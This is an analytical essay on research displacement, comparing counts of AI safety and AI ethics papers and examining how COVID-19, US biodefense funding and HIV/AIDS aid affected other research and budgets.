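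Few safety papers cover the subjects closest to the public warnings. Over the six years, 14 were on scheming and deception by AI systems, 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities, 2 on control (keeping a system safe even if it is trying to subvert its developers) and 1 on biological risk. Together these 28 papers make up 1.3% of safety papers. Much of the rest has obvious uses in current products. For example, a company that sells a chatbot wants it to refuse certain requests, whether or not it could ever cause a global catastrophe.

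If safety papers crowded out ethics papers at these conferences, most of the displacement came from work on jailbreaks and interpretability. Fear of catastrophe may still have motivated the people who did that work, even if their abstracts don't mention it. An interpretability researcher, for example, can spend years studying small models in the hope of eventually detecting deception in a large one.

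As popular safety subjects grew, some others lost share, but the number of papers on them did not fall. Agent foundations, the most theoretical part of the field, went from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 (6 of 34) to 0.6% in 2025 (7 or 8 of 1,282). Research on understanding models fell from 55.9% to 32.5% over the same period, while rising from 19 papers to about 417. Newcomers went mainly into attacking and constraining language models. Some of them might have chosen theory if those subjects had attracted less attention.

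The concentration matters more if the popular subjects contribute little. Interpretability alone accounts for 35% of safety papers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the main approach to interpretability, treats it as an open question whether interpretability helps with safety tasks such as detecting deception, and whether other methods would do just as well. If they would, some of those 761 papers took up effort that would have been much more useful elsewhere, including in other safety research.

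The figure of 28 papers almost certainly understates the work on catastrophe, because Silva and Oduro left out workshops, journals, preprints and industry reports. They also left out conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where tests of dangerous capabilities might appear. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, point out that safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own and that its researchers often release their latest work as preprints and blog posts. They therefore added papers from 35 prominent laboratories and individual researchers. Work on ethics also appears outside these conferences, including in journals, so it is hard to say which field the conference counts understate more.

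### Three sizes for one field

Researchers who count safety papers get very different totals, mostly because they are counting different things.

| Count | What "safety" includes | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Silva and Oduro | Misalignment, misuse and loss of control of highly capable systems | 2,182 at ten conferences, 2020–25 |
| Roytburg and Miller | The above, plus robustness and explanation of ordinary models | 2,874 at twelve conferences, 2020–25 |
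| ETO | A broad range of work, including algorithmic fairness and gender bias | About 45,000 articles, 2018–23 |

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to discard papers whose main contribution was not to safety or ethics, which left 6,442. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both. By this count, the two fields were almost the same size over the whole period, whereas Silva and Oduro found about twice as many ethics papers as safety papers.

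Silva and Oduro compared the two classifications on 4,317 papers that both covered. They agreed with 81% of the ethics labels but only 27% of the safety labels, and put most of the remaining safety papers under reliability or general machine learning. So people broadly agree on what counts as ethics research, and the dispute over size is about what counts as safety research. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) also takes a wide view of safety, and much of the literature it reviews is about keeping software agents from doing damage as they learn by trial and error. If such work counts as safety, then safety overtook ethics before 2025, or may have been ahead all along.

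The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research group at Georgetown University, uses the widest definition of the three. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that safety research grew 312% between 2018 and 2023 but still made up only about 2% of AI research. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* includes algorithmic fairness and gender bias among the subjects of safety research. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that the group had deliberately chosen a definition that went beyond existential risk, while people in the field were arguing over whether "safety" should be that broad.

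These totals are estimates. ETO trained its classifier on rules of thumb, such as keywords, and accepted a rule if at least 74% of the papers it picked out were correct (*How we define AI safety tools*). But the definition of safety matters more than the classifier's errors. Because it includes fairness, a new paper on biased hiring software counts as growth in safety, and the totals can't show one field displacing the other. American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, and Chinese output by 365%, according to the country breakdown in ETO's *AI safety*. Silva and Oduro's 38-fold rise and the 2% figure can both be right, though the first could be cited to argue that safety is taking over and the second to argue that it remains neglected.

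### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller mainly studied whether the two fields work together. They mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in their collection and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. Random pairing would give about half.

Roytburg and Miller write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but in their detailed results the 5% are authors. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author, and the best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of these chains. They conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few people. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people connect everyone else in most networks, so the concentration is weak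 evidence about safety and ethics in particular.

The evidence that the two fields are far apart is also mixed. A chain of five steps or fewer links 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the field labels are shuffled, so the fields are further apart than expected by chance. But such a chain links only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure they are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

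In this network, 51% of authors had matched keywords from both lists, which seems hard to reconcile with 83.1% of collaborations staying within one field. The published percentages fit together exactly if every author belongs to one of two groups, which suggests that Roytburg and Miller either excluded the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side. If so, the 83.1% figure describes a sharper divide than most repeat authors experience. However, the threshold for counting as mixed is low, since a single paper that uses terms from both lists is enough.

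Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences and 1,780 on safety, and used a language model to score how far each one dealt with the other field. The model classed 95.4% as disengaged. Of the rest, 72 papers set the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 attacked the other field. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other field, but only 1.5% of them did.

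Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define "disengagement" as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scoring can't detect a refusal. A paper on making image recognition robust to noise counts as disengaged if it never mentions ethics, even if the omission only reflects its topic. The two researchers describe the divide between safety and ethics as a struggle over scarce resources, including attention and funding, but they studied neither and say funding is outside their paper's scope.

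If Séb Krier's reply to the critics is right, we would expect separate communities, because people who specialise write with others in their specialty and cite what they need. But we would also expect them if the two groups were competing for the same students and grants, since rivals have little reason to write papers together. A map of co-authors can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't show who applied to which fund. Roytburg and Miller mention the distraction argument as one source of the divide but decline to judge whether it is correct.

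The separation between the two fields is weak evidence against one form of displacement, in which established ethics researchers move into safety. If many had moved, they would probably have brought old co-authors along or kept writing with them, and the fields would be more closely linked. The separation doesn't show whether safety drew newcomers away from ethics, because newcomers can choose a field before they have any co-authors.

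The best evidence would come from following individual researchers over time, but nobody seems to have done this for AI. The closest evidence available is that 51% of authors had mixed keywords, but that figure doesn't show which subject came first or whether the author gave up the other one. One could use Roytburg and Miller's data to count the researchers who had published only on ethics by 2022 but were publishing only on safety by 2025, and compare them with those who went the other way. Few may have moved in either direction, since changing subject is hard for an established researcher. The comparison would give only a partial answer, because it would miss students who chose safety over ethics before they had published anything.

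## What happened to other medical research during COVID-19

Established researchers seldom change subject from one year to the next, but many did in 2020. COVID-19 is the largest recorded test of whether a sudden new priority displaces other research. Funders and journals prioritized it within weeks, and because medical papers carry detailed subject labels, researchers can check what happened to thousands of other topics. But the pandemic also closed laboratories and schools, which no warning about AI has done, so other research could have declined in 2020 even if nobody had switched to studying the virus.

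### Research topics before and after January 2020

Riccaboni and Verginer (2022), in *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific research*, studied 3.6 million papers from 2019 and 2020 in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. They treated each of PubMed's 28,318 subject headings as a topic and calculated the fraction of its 2020 papers that also concerned COVID-19, which was 96% for ageusia (loss of taste). They counted a topic as closely related to COVID-19 if the fraction was at least 80% and as unrelated if it was below 20%.

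They then used a method called difference-in-differences. Comparing the related topics before and after the outbreak would not isolate its effect, because other things might have changed in the same year. Comparing related with unrelated topics in 2020 would not do so either, because the two groups might always have differed. The method combines the two comparisons:

1. Measure how much the affected topics changed.
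2. Measure how much the unaffected topics changed over the same period.
3. Subtract the second change from the first.

The result is the effect of the event if the two groups would have changed in parallel without it. Riccaboni and Verginer checked that the groups had changed in parallel during 2019.

Because they worked with logarithms, subtracting one change from the other is the same as dividing one growth factor by the other. The average closely related topic had 5.9 times as many papers in 2020 as in 2019, and the average unrelated topic had 0.90 times as many. Dividing 5.9 by 0.90 gives roughly the 6.5-fold increase they report. The table shows the same calculation applied to their estimates for other kinds of paper.

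| Papers counted | Change in unrelated topics | Closely related topics, relative to 2019 | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | −10% | 5.9 times | 6.5 times |
| All papers, weighted by how often the journal is cited | −16% | 7.3 times | 8.7 times |
| Papers free to read in PubMed's archive | +5% | 6.5 times | 6.2 times |
| Reports of clinical trials | −24% | 1.6 times | 2.1 times |
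| Papers that list a grant | −13% | 3.0 times | 3.5 times |
| Papers that list a grant from before 2019 | −23% | 2.4 times | 3.1 times |

In a second version of the analysis, which used the exact fraction of COVID-19 papers instead of three groups, unrelated topics lost 12% of their papers, or 19% after weighting.

### A control group without a control

Riccaboni and Verginer conclude that COVID-19 displaced other biomedical research. Their evidence is a fall of 10% to 12% in unrelated topics. The difference-in-differences method uses those topics as the control group for the related ones, but they have no control group of their own. The fall is thus a plain before-and-after comparison, which includes the effects of closed laboratories and everything else that happened to science in 2020. If COVID-19 research did displace other work, the control group was affected too, and the 6.5-fold figure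 slightly exaggerates the growth of the related topics.

The size of the fall also depends on which topics are included. The first version of the paper, *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientific Research* (2021), excluded topics with fewer than five papers a month, leaving about 19,000. In that version, journal-weighted output on topics unrelated to COVID-19 fell by about 3% between 2019 and 2020, compared with 16% to 19% in the published version. The two versions differ in other ways, but rare topics could account for much of the gap because the method gives a topic with ten papers as much weight as one with a thousand.

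Neither version compares 2020 output with L₀, what output would have been without the pandemic. Output on unrelated topics had been growing before 2020. If it would have grown by another 5% that year, a 3% fall left it about 8% below L₀.

The figures on grants are better evidence that resources moved. Grants awarded before 2019 can't have been meant for COVID-19, yet the number of papers on closely related topics that listed them more than doubled. Some of these grants may have been for research on other coronaviruses, and using those for COVID-19 was hardly a diversion. The 23% fall in papers on unrelated topics that listed pre-2019 grants is less informative, because some old grants run out every year and the number would have fallen in 2020 even without a pandemic.

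### Scientists who did no COVID-19 research

A paper from 2020 usually reports work that began earlier, so Gao, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists*, asked senior researchers in the United States and Europe about new projects as well as papers. They ran surveys in April 2020 and January 2021, with 6,982 respondents in total, and asked about projects in the second.

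About a third of respondents did some COVID-19 research in 2020, and their hours, papers and new projects hardly changed from 2019. The others reported working 5% less, publishing 9% fewer papers, submitting 15% fewer and starting 36% fewer projects. A typical scientist starts about three projects a year, so each of them started about one fewer. Across the whole sample, the share who started no projects rose from 9% to 27%.

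The 36% loss doesn't measure how much research COVID-19 displaced, because it covers only people who had not switched to COVID-19 research. The pandemic could still have displaced some of their projects if funders had moved the money or collaborators had become too busy with the virus, but the survey doesn't show how often this happened.

Direct switching would have occurred in the other group, whose total stayed the same. Suppose 90 scientists normally start three projects each. In 2020, the 30 who do some COVID-19 research start 90 projects as usual, and the other 60 start about 115 instead of 180. If half of the first group's projects concern COVID-19, switching has cost other subjects 45 projects, while 65 have disappeared among people who never switched. (The half is a guess, since Gao and colleagues don't report how many of the projects were about COVID-19.)

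The groups may also have differed from the start. Scientists with free time, open laboratories and no small children at home were probably more able to take up a new subject, and they would have had a better year even if they hadn't. People also chose whether to answer the survey, and those who had a bad year may have been more likely to respond.

### Medicine compared with other fields

If COVID-19 took money and staff from other research, other medical research should have suffered more than fields that had little to offer against a virus. Farji-Brener and Amador-Vargas (2023) tested this in *Collateral damage* by counting papers for 14 medical keywords, such as tuberculosis and stroke, and 14 keywords from other fields, leaving out papers that mentioned COVID-19. They compared the changes from 2019 to 2020 and 2021 with normal yearly growth since 2015.

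Papers on coronaviruses rose from about 900 a year to more than 40,000 in 2020. But growth slowed significantly for only 6 of the 14 medical keywords, compared with 10 of the 14 non-medical ones. The difference is not statistically significant, and it is the opposite of what we would expect if coronavirus research had displaced other medical research.

This comparison gives the medical topics a control group, which Riccaboni and Verginer's unrelated topics lacked. It suggests that most of the slowdown came from something that affected all of science, such as lockdowns. However, 28 keywords are too few to rule out a moderate extra loss in medicine. Some of the other fields may also have lost researchers to pandemic research. Psychology was among the hardest hit, and psychologists had good reason to study people in lockdown. Farji-Brener and Amador-Vargas add that new money for COVID-19 may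 have protected other medical research, or that its losses may not have appeared in journals by 2021.

Seidlmayer, Melnychuk and colleagues (2024), in *Research topic displacement and the lack of interdisciplinarity*, found signs of displacement within medicine. The share of papers about heart and cardiovascular disease fell in 2020 as research on coronaviruses surged. The study compared this surge with the research responses to HIV, SARS, swine flu, Ebola and Zika, and only the response to HIV was similar in scale. Research on HIV and several of the other viruses also lost share as coronavirus research grew.

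These figures are shares of all papers, so they can fall even if the number of papers on a subject doesn't. PubMed added about 1.8 million papers a year in this period, and about 4% of those from 2020 were about COVID-19. If scientists had still written all their other papers, a subject with 5.0% of the total would have fallen to about 4.8% without losing any papers. Seidlmayer and colleagues conclude that COVID-19 at least partly displaced work on other diseases, but their analysis does not separate this automatic fall in share from a real drop in research.

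Research on COVID-19 was a small part of what scientists published, even though the pandemic dominated the news for two years. *How COVID-19 affected academic publishing*, a study of 17 million papers, found that such research made up 3.7% of English-language output from 2020 to 2022, close to the 4% figure above.

### Closures, childcare, journals and redirection

**Closed laboratories.** In April 2020 senior researchers were working about seven hours a week less than before the pandemic. According to the laboratory magazine CLP, those who depended on laboratories, such as biologists and chemists, lost more research time than mathematicians and economists. *Global snapshot of the effects of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a survey of materials scientists, found that those in Japan resumed work after about a month, much sooner than those in Europe and the United States. These losses would have occurred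 even if no researcher had taken an interest in the virus. But closures can't fully explain the fall in new projects, because Gao and colleagues found a similar fall in nearly all fields, including those that need little equipment.

Companies and hospitals had suspended about 1,200 clinical trials by July 2020. *Using Scientific Articles on COVID-19 to Introduce the Nature of Scientific Knowledge* cites an estimate by Michael Lauer of the US National Institutes of Health that the pandemic halted or disrupted about 80% of trials. According to *How have COVID‐19 stringency measures changed scholarly activity?*, researchers registered fewer new trials but published more articles where lockdowns were stricter. This may be because people stuck at home wrote opinion pieces and papers based on old data.

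The 24% fall in trial publications is harder to explain, because most trials reported in 2020 must have been well under way before the lockdowns. There were also too few reports of COVID-19 trials to have taken the place of the missing papers. Riccaboni and Verginer counted 8,485 trial reports for 2020, and only 212 had the COVID-19 heading, while a 24% fall in the rest would be about 2,600 papers. Part of the fall may come from the database, where staff add some labels by hand months after publication, so the latest year is undercounted.

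**Childcare.** Researchers with children aged five or under lost 17% more research time than colleagues in similar fields, according to CLP. Women and parents of young children also reported the largest falls in new projects. A scientist teaching her children at home had less time for cancer research whether or not her colleagues had turned to COVID-19.

Papers on COVID-19 displaced other research in leading journals because the number of papers per issue hardly changed. *Competing with a pandemic* (Bian and Lin, 2020) found that three major medical journals printed 3.7 full research papers per issue before the outbreak and 3.5 afterwards. *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on publication dynamics and non-COVID-19 research production* projected from the earlier output of nine journals that they would publish 1,632 papers on other subjects between February and December 2020. They published 1,344,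 or 18% fewer.

A paper that one journal rejects can still appear in another, so the 288 missing papers may have been published in journals with fewer readers. This would explain why Riccaboni and Verginer found larger losses for unrelated topics when they weighted papers by journal. Many journals also rushed COVID-19 papers through review. If this delayed another paper from December 2020 to January 2021, the delay would appear as a loss in a count for 2020.

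Some researchers switched to studying the pandemic. In *The pandemic and changes in early career researchers' career prospects*, 23% of about 800 respondents said they had switched to pandemic-related research, and 72% said they had not. In *COVID-19 and the academy*, 37% of US university scientists named the chance to explore new topics as a benefit. But some researchers switched because their laboratories had closed and could reopen only if they studied the virus. They might otherwise have done no laboratory work at all, so switching displaced less other research than the number of switchers suggests.

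Farji-Brener and Amador-Vargas give examples of how research funding changed during the pandemic. Britain's national research funder told scientists how they could repurpose existing grants for COVID-19, which is crowding out in the strict sense. The NIH received additional money, so its spending on the virus did not have to come from other diseases. Cancer Research UK cut its research funding by $54 million because it raised less from donors, and it would have had to do so even if nobody had studied COVID-19.

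COVID-19 therefore did draw attention and money away from other medical research, most clearly when scientists used existing grants to study it and leading journals gave it space. But this shift probably explains less of the fall in other research than the pandemic's disruption of work does, because medicine did no worse than other fields and scientists who never worked on COVID-19 also lost many projects.

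### Whether output recovered

The monthly figures in the first version of Riccaboni and Verginer's study show that the number of papers on topics unrelated to COVID-19 dipped in May 2020 and then quickly returned to its earlier level. The numbers of trial reports and of papers that listed grants had not recovered by the end of the year, although delays in labelling papers make the figures for the last two months unreliable. Gao and colleagues found that researchers' working hours also mostly recovered, from 14% below normal in April 2020 to 4% below in January 2021.

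A scientist who started two projects in 2020 instead of three might not publish less until years later, because scientists can keep publishing for a while by finishing old work. Papers unrelated to COVID-19 also had about 5% fewer first-time pairs of co-authors in 2020, another sign of a delayed loss. The decline was larger among preprints from the second half of the year.

Farji-Brener and Amador-Vargas still found slower growth when they included 2021. Mayowski, Meagher and colleagues surveyed the same people in both years for *Continued impact of COVID-19 pandemic on clinical and translational science early-career researchers* (2022), and 74% reported each time that the pandemic had affected their research in multiple ways. These studies end too early to show whether researchers only postponed the projects they didn't start in 2020.

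The delay between starting a project and publishing it also matters for AI. If warnings about extinction had discouraged people from starting projects on bias in 2023, papers on bias could still have increased in 2024 as earlier projects were presented at conferences. The conference counts for 2025 are therefore a better test than those for 2024.

### What it costs to change subject

In normal times researchers have strong reasons to stay with their existing topics. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers, who also worked on the surveys with Gao, estimated how much money it takes to get them to change. He used data on 453 NIH calls for applications from 2006 to 2009, each inviting research on a particular disease, population or method. He measured how close each call was to scientists' published work, and estimated how their willingness to apply depended on that distance and on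 the money available, allowing for the competition they expected.

Scientists were much more willing to apply for grants close to their current work. In the 2018 working paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers estimated that moving a scientist by one standard deviation in subject matter took four times the funding, or about $1 million more a year. He describes this as a qualitatively small difference in subject. But the published article suggests that targeted calls attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

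Researchers who move also tend to have less influence in their new area. Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues call this the pivot penalty in their study of millions of papers and patents, *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025). They measured a pivot by comparing the journals a paper cites with those its author had cited in the previous few years, on a scale from 0 (the same mix of journals) to 1 (no overlap). Among papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were in the most-cited 5% for their field and year, compared with 2.2% of papers with the largest pivots.

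Hill and colleagues also found a penalty when outside events, including COVID-19, pushed researchers out of an old subject or pulled them into a new one. This suggests that the penalty may not arise only because less successful researchers are the ones who change subjects. Papers on the virus attracted many citations, but those by researchers from distant fields did worse than those by researchers already working on related subjects.

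Changing fields seems to put even students at a disadvantage. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) followed applicants to doctoral programmes at one large research university. Those who applied in a different discipline from their earlier studies were less likely to get in. Among those who enrolled, the average change of discipline was associated with a 10.7% lower rate of graduation at any given point in the programme. The applicants who changed discipline also had slightly weaker academic records, and the disadvantage might be smaller at a less selective university.

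COVID-19 temporarily weakened these reasons for researchers to stay in their fields. New grants and fast publication became available when many researchers could not do their usual work. Warnings about AI did not stop fairness researchers from working, so a similar rush out of their field would be surprising. Still, some AI topics are closely related. Someone who tests language models for racial bias can learn to test them for dangerous capabilities without changing discipline, and the penalty for such a move may be small. Differences in funding or prestige between AI safety and AI ethics could also sway students who have not yet specialised.

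## Two disputes over research and aid budgets: biodefense and HIV/AIDS

American microbiologists argued about displacement fifteen years before COVID-19 closed laboratories, and their dispute was mainly about money. In autumn 2001, anthrax spores sent through the US mail killed five people. From the 2003 budget onwards, NIH's National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) received about $1.5 billion a year for biodefense, meaning research on drugs and vaccines against germs that an attacker might release. Birmingham (2003), in *The growing pains of biodefense*, noted that AIDS research had taken more than 20 years to reach a similar sum.

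In early 2005, 758 microbiologists signed an open letter to NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, which *Science* published on 4 March. Richard Ebright of Rutgers University was the main organiser. The Daily Princetonian's *Biologists criticize NIH focus* (2005) reported that the letter described a diversion of funds to research with little public health value and "a crisis for NIH-supported microbiological research". According to California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*, the signatories had received NIH grants in bacteriology and mycology (the study of fungi) or had helped to award them. They knew the field well and also stood to lose from the change.

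### How the microbiologists counted

The letter compared grants awarded in fiscal years 1996 to 2000 with those awarded from fiscal 2001 to January 2005. "Model" microorganisms are species that biologists study to learn how cells work in general.

| Subject of the grant | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 | Change in total | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely bioweapons, such as anthrax and plague | 33 | 497 | 15 times | 17 times |
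| Model microorganisms | 490 | 289 | −41% | −32% |
| Other microbes that cause disease | 627 | 457 | −27% | −16% |

The last column, which is not in the letter, adjusts for the second period being eight months shorter than the first, a flaw that NIAID pointed out in its reply. The adjustment removes about a quarter of the fall for model organisms and two fifths of the fall for other pathogens.

At its yearly rates from 1996 to 2000, NIH would have awarded about 970 grants in the last two categories during the second period. It awarded 746, about 220 fewer. It also awarded about 470 more grants for likely bioweapons than it would have at the old rate. Even if all 220 had gone to biodefense instead, they would account for less than half of that increase, so the rest must have been additional.

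This calculation assumes that, without biodefense, the other categories would have kept receiving grants at their old rate. But Congress was doubling NIH's budget at the time, so that rate might have risen. In that case L₀, the number of grants they would have received without biodefense, was higher than 970, and the shortfall was larger than 220.

### How NIAID counted

NIAID replied on 17 March with *Questions and Answers Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005). It objected that the letter's analysis covered grants from only four of NIH's review panels, although 21 panels reviewed successful NIAID applications on bacterial physiology in 2000 and 30 did by 2004. It also objected to the keyword searches, since "plague" appears in many grant summaries that have nothing to do with the plague bacterium. NIAID's own figures covered the whole institute.

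| NIAID | 2000 | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-biodefense budget | $1,744 million | $2,445 million | $2,646 million |
| Biodefense budget | $33 million | $1,162 million | $1,658 million |
| Non-biodefense project grants | 3,168 | 3,478 | 3,280 |
| Biodefense project grants | 82 | 491 | 887 |

(The 2003 biodefense figure leaves out $371 million for buildings, and the grant numbers for 2005 are estimates.)

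The non-biodefense budget grew by 52% in five years, about as fast as NIH's spending on everything other than biodefense. NIAID also claimed that the administration had already decided to spend the money on biodefense, and that if NIH had not received it, the Department of Defense or the Department of Homeland Security would have. By this account, microbiologists would not have had another $1.5 billion for tuberculosis or *E. coli* without the anthrax attacks.

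That is a good answer to the charge that NIAID took $1.5 billion from other research, but a weaker one to the figures for model organisms, because the two sides were counting different things.

NIAID's "non-biodefense" category includes AIDS, allergies and organ transplants. Basic bacteriology is a small part of it and could shrink while the total grew.

The letter counted awards, whereas NIAID seems to have counted all the grants it was paying for in a given year. Its total for 2004 is 4,117, but only 1,161 applications succeeded that year. The number of running grants changes more slowly than the number of new awards. If a field wins 100 five-year grants every year, it has 500 running at any time. If it wins only 60 the next year, new awards fall by 40%, but running grants fall by just 8%, to 460.

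NIAID's spending on non-biodefense project grants rose by 40% between 2000 and 2005, but the number of those grants rose by less than 4%, because the average grant grew from about $367,000 a year to $495,000. An institute can therefore spend far more on a subject while hardly improving a scientist's chance of getting a grant.

NIAID also reclassified some grants. Before 2003, grants to study anthrax often came out of general microbiology funds. NIAID then moved them to the biodefense budget, which freed money for other germs. In a count by budget, this move reduces the number of non-biodefense grants even though nobody has lost one. Biodefense money also paid for research on tuberculosis, salmonella and shigella, which the letter had listed as important for public health. NIAID's spending on shigella rose by 560% between 2000 and 2004. Much of the result therefore depends on what counts as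 biodefense, just as the size of AI safety depends on whether fairness counts as part of it.

### What NIH's grant records showed

Miller's *NIH scientists criticize agency* reported that a second letter to Zerhouni soon followed, from 77 of NIH's own researchers. They complained about the neglect of basic science but avoided blaming biodefense. Zerhouni agreed to meet the organisers of both letters. NIH held a meeting on 3 May and published lists of its bacteriology grants for each year from 2000 to 2004, along with the search terms used to find them (*Biodefense Microbiology Meeting*, 2005).

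The slides for that meeting, NIH (2005), include figures for the four disputed panels. The table adds them together. "Special panels" are temporary groups that took some of the applications in the same subjects.

| | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants approved by the four regular panels | 222 | 228 | 225 | 144 | 119 |
| Grants approved by their special panels | 54 | 27 | 39 | 197 | 123 |
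| All grants | 276 | 255 | 264 | 341 | 242 |
| Applications | 876 | 785 | 741 | 973 | 982 |
| Success rate | 32% | 32% | 36% | 35% | 25% |

Counting only the regular panels gives a fall of 46% between 2000 and 2004, but including the special panels reduces it to 12%. Much of the apparent collapse came from NIH sending applications to different reviewers, as NIAID had said. However, these figures don't separate biodefense from other work. If the special panels handled many applications on anthrax, other bacteriology lost more than 12%.

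The slides also list the grants by institute. NIAID, which had the biodefense money, funded 158 of them in 2000 and 154 in 2004. The number funded by the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, which supports basic biology, fell from 94 to 71, two thirds of the total loss. NIAID's biodefense programme cannot have taken money directly from another institute's budget. It could have reduced the other institute's grants indirectly if managers there thought bacteria were now NIAID's responsibility, but the slides contain no evidence either way.

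NIH said grants had fallen in bacteriology and across the agency because its budget had stopped doubling. The timing fits this explanation, since grants peaked in 2003, the first year of the large biodefense budget, and fell in 2004, when growth in the rest of NIH's budget slowed from 10% to 5%. Growth slowed to 2% the following year. But Congress might have counted the biodefense money towards its goal of doubling NIH's budget. If it did, other research would have received more without biodefense, and NIAID's claim that the money was purely additional would be overstated.

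### Whether investigators left

The letter complained of an exodus of investigators and institutions as well as money. In principle, NIAID's critics could have been right about the people even if NIAID was right about the money. A university could build a high-security anthrax laboratory and hire two bacteriologists to run it without anyone else losing a grant, but those two might otherwise have spent their careers on antibiotic resistance.

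Carol Gross, a microbiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, believed something like this was happening. She told UCSF that the effect on the community was "pretty devastating", especially for young people entering the field. Biodefense grants were attractive. In 2004 they averaged about $644,000 a year, against $464,000 for NIAID's other project grants, and the success rates were similar (26% and 24%).

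When asked about researchers leaving for biodefense, NIAID did not deny it, but answered that they were still contributing to knowledge of infectious disease and that influenza specialists had helped with SARS in 2003 without harming influenza research. That is reasonable for a short emergency, but a researcher who builds a laboratory around anthrax may not return to their earlier field.

The application figures suggest that bacteriologists did not leave the field in large numbers. If they had, those who stayed should have faced less competition, as in Kitcher's model of two rival approaches. Instead, applications to the disputed panels and their special panels rose by 12% between 2000 and 2004, and the success rate fell. The field seems to have lacked money rather than applicants. However, some of the applications may have been for anthrax research, so the totals could hide a shift between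 topics. Neither side tracked whether individual scientists changed topics.

### The anthrax vaccine bill

NIAID concluded in 2005 that biodefense money "did not and will not divert resources" from research on other infectious diseases. Two years earlier, however, it had done something close to diverting resources. According to Birmingham, the administration told the institute to obtain 25 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. Congress removed the extra $250 million planned for this from the budget because it thought NIH should not buy medicines, but the administration still wanted the vaccine. NIAID's director, Anthony Fauci, called the result "an unfunded mandate".

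The bill, later reduced to $233 million, was spread over two years. Fauci decided that half of the 2003 payment would come from the biodefense budget and half from AIDS and other non-biodefense research. The biodefense budget would cover all of the 2004 payment. To find the money, NIAID shortened new grants by six months, so a five-year grant lasted four and a half. AIDS researchers were furious and persuaded two members of Congress to protest.

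If the two payments were equal, non-biodefense research lost about $58 million, or a little over 2% of its 2003 budget. NIAID's table doesn't show the loss because that budget still grew by 14%, and we know about it only because somebody recorded where the money came from. This was crowding out in the strict sense, like the British grants that scientists repurposed for COVID-19, but far smaller than a reader would infer from the letter's 41%.

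### Later assessments

Miller compared the two sides' figures in *Biodefense spending by the numbers* (2005) and found no clear picture. Fang and Casadevall (2009) reported that NIH's budget had fallen by 13% after inflation in five years. They argued that when officials set more of the priorities while budgets shrink, projects that scientists propose themselves suffer most. They also cited a 46% drop between 2000 and 2007 in awards of R01s, the standard NIH grant for such projects. Their evidence supports the complaint about basic research, but biodefense was only one of many official priorities, and the shrinking budget would have hurt basic research even without biodefense spending.

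Biodefense research was also expensive. *Pathogen Security* describes an analysis by Dias and colleagues that compared the number of papers produced per million dollars before and after 2002, when new security rules for dangerous germs came in.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 |
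| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (not covered by the rules) | 26 | 17 |

These figures show why it matters whether money is new or diverted. A new million dollars for anthrax after 2002 produced about three papers and took nothing from other research. Taking the same million from *Klebsiella*, a common cause of hospital infections, would have added three papers on anthrax but prevented 17 others. These averages are rough. A vaccine may be worth more than any number of papers, and the averages ignore the kind of research and the cost of new buildings.

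"Biodefense" remained a broad label, and Sell and Watson (2013) found that most programmes in the proposed US civilian biodefense budget for 2014 also had other aims, such as basic research on infectious disease. Critics still thought biodefense received too large a share. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation compared NIH's $1.77 billion for biodefense in 2006 with its $3.1 billion for all other infectious diseases except HIV/AIDS, which together killed about 160,000 Americans a year. As in the dispute over ocean plastic, the comparison is evidence of an imbalance, but it doesn't show that biodefense took money away from other research.

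### Aid for HIV/AIDS

AIDS researchers were losing money in the dispute over the anthrax vaccine, but in global health, at about the same time, specialists in other diseases were complaining about AIDS funding. Rich countries had greatly increased their aid for HIV/AIDS, mainly through a new American programme and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. People who worked on family planning or basic health care feared that the increase was coming out of their own funding.

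In *Has donor prioritization of HIV/AIDS displaced aid for other health issues?* (2008), the political scientist Jeremy Shiffman tracked aid in four categories from 1992 to 2005: HIV/AIDS, population (chiefly family planning and reproductive health), control of other infectious diseases, and health systems development. He used aid records from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, supplemented from other sources.

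Several trends suggested displacement. The share of aid that went to HIV/AIDS rose quickly while aid for population stagnated, and the United States gave HIV/AIDS especially high priority. In several African countries, HIV aid roughly matched or exceeded the entire national health budget. But total aid for health and population quadrupled, so a smaller share did not have to mean less money. Shiffman concluded that displacement had probably occurred, but the growth in total aid had reduced its effect.

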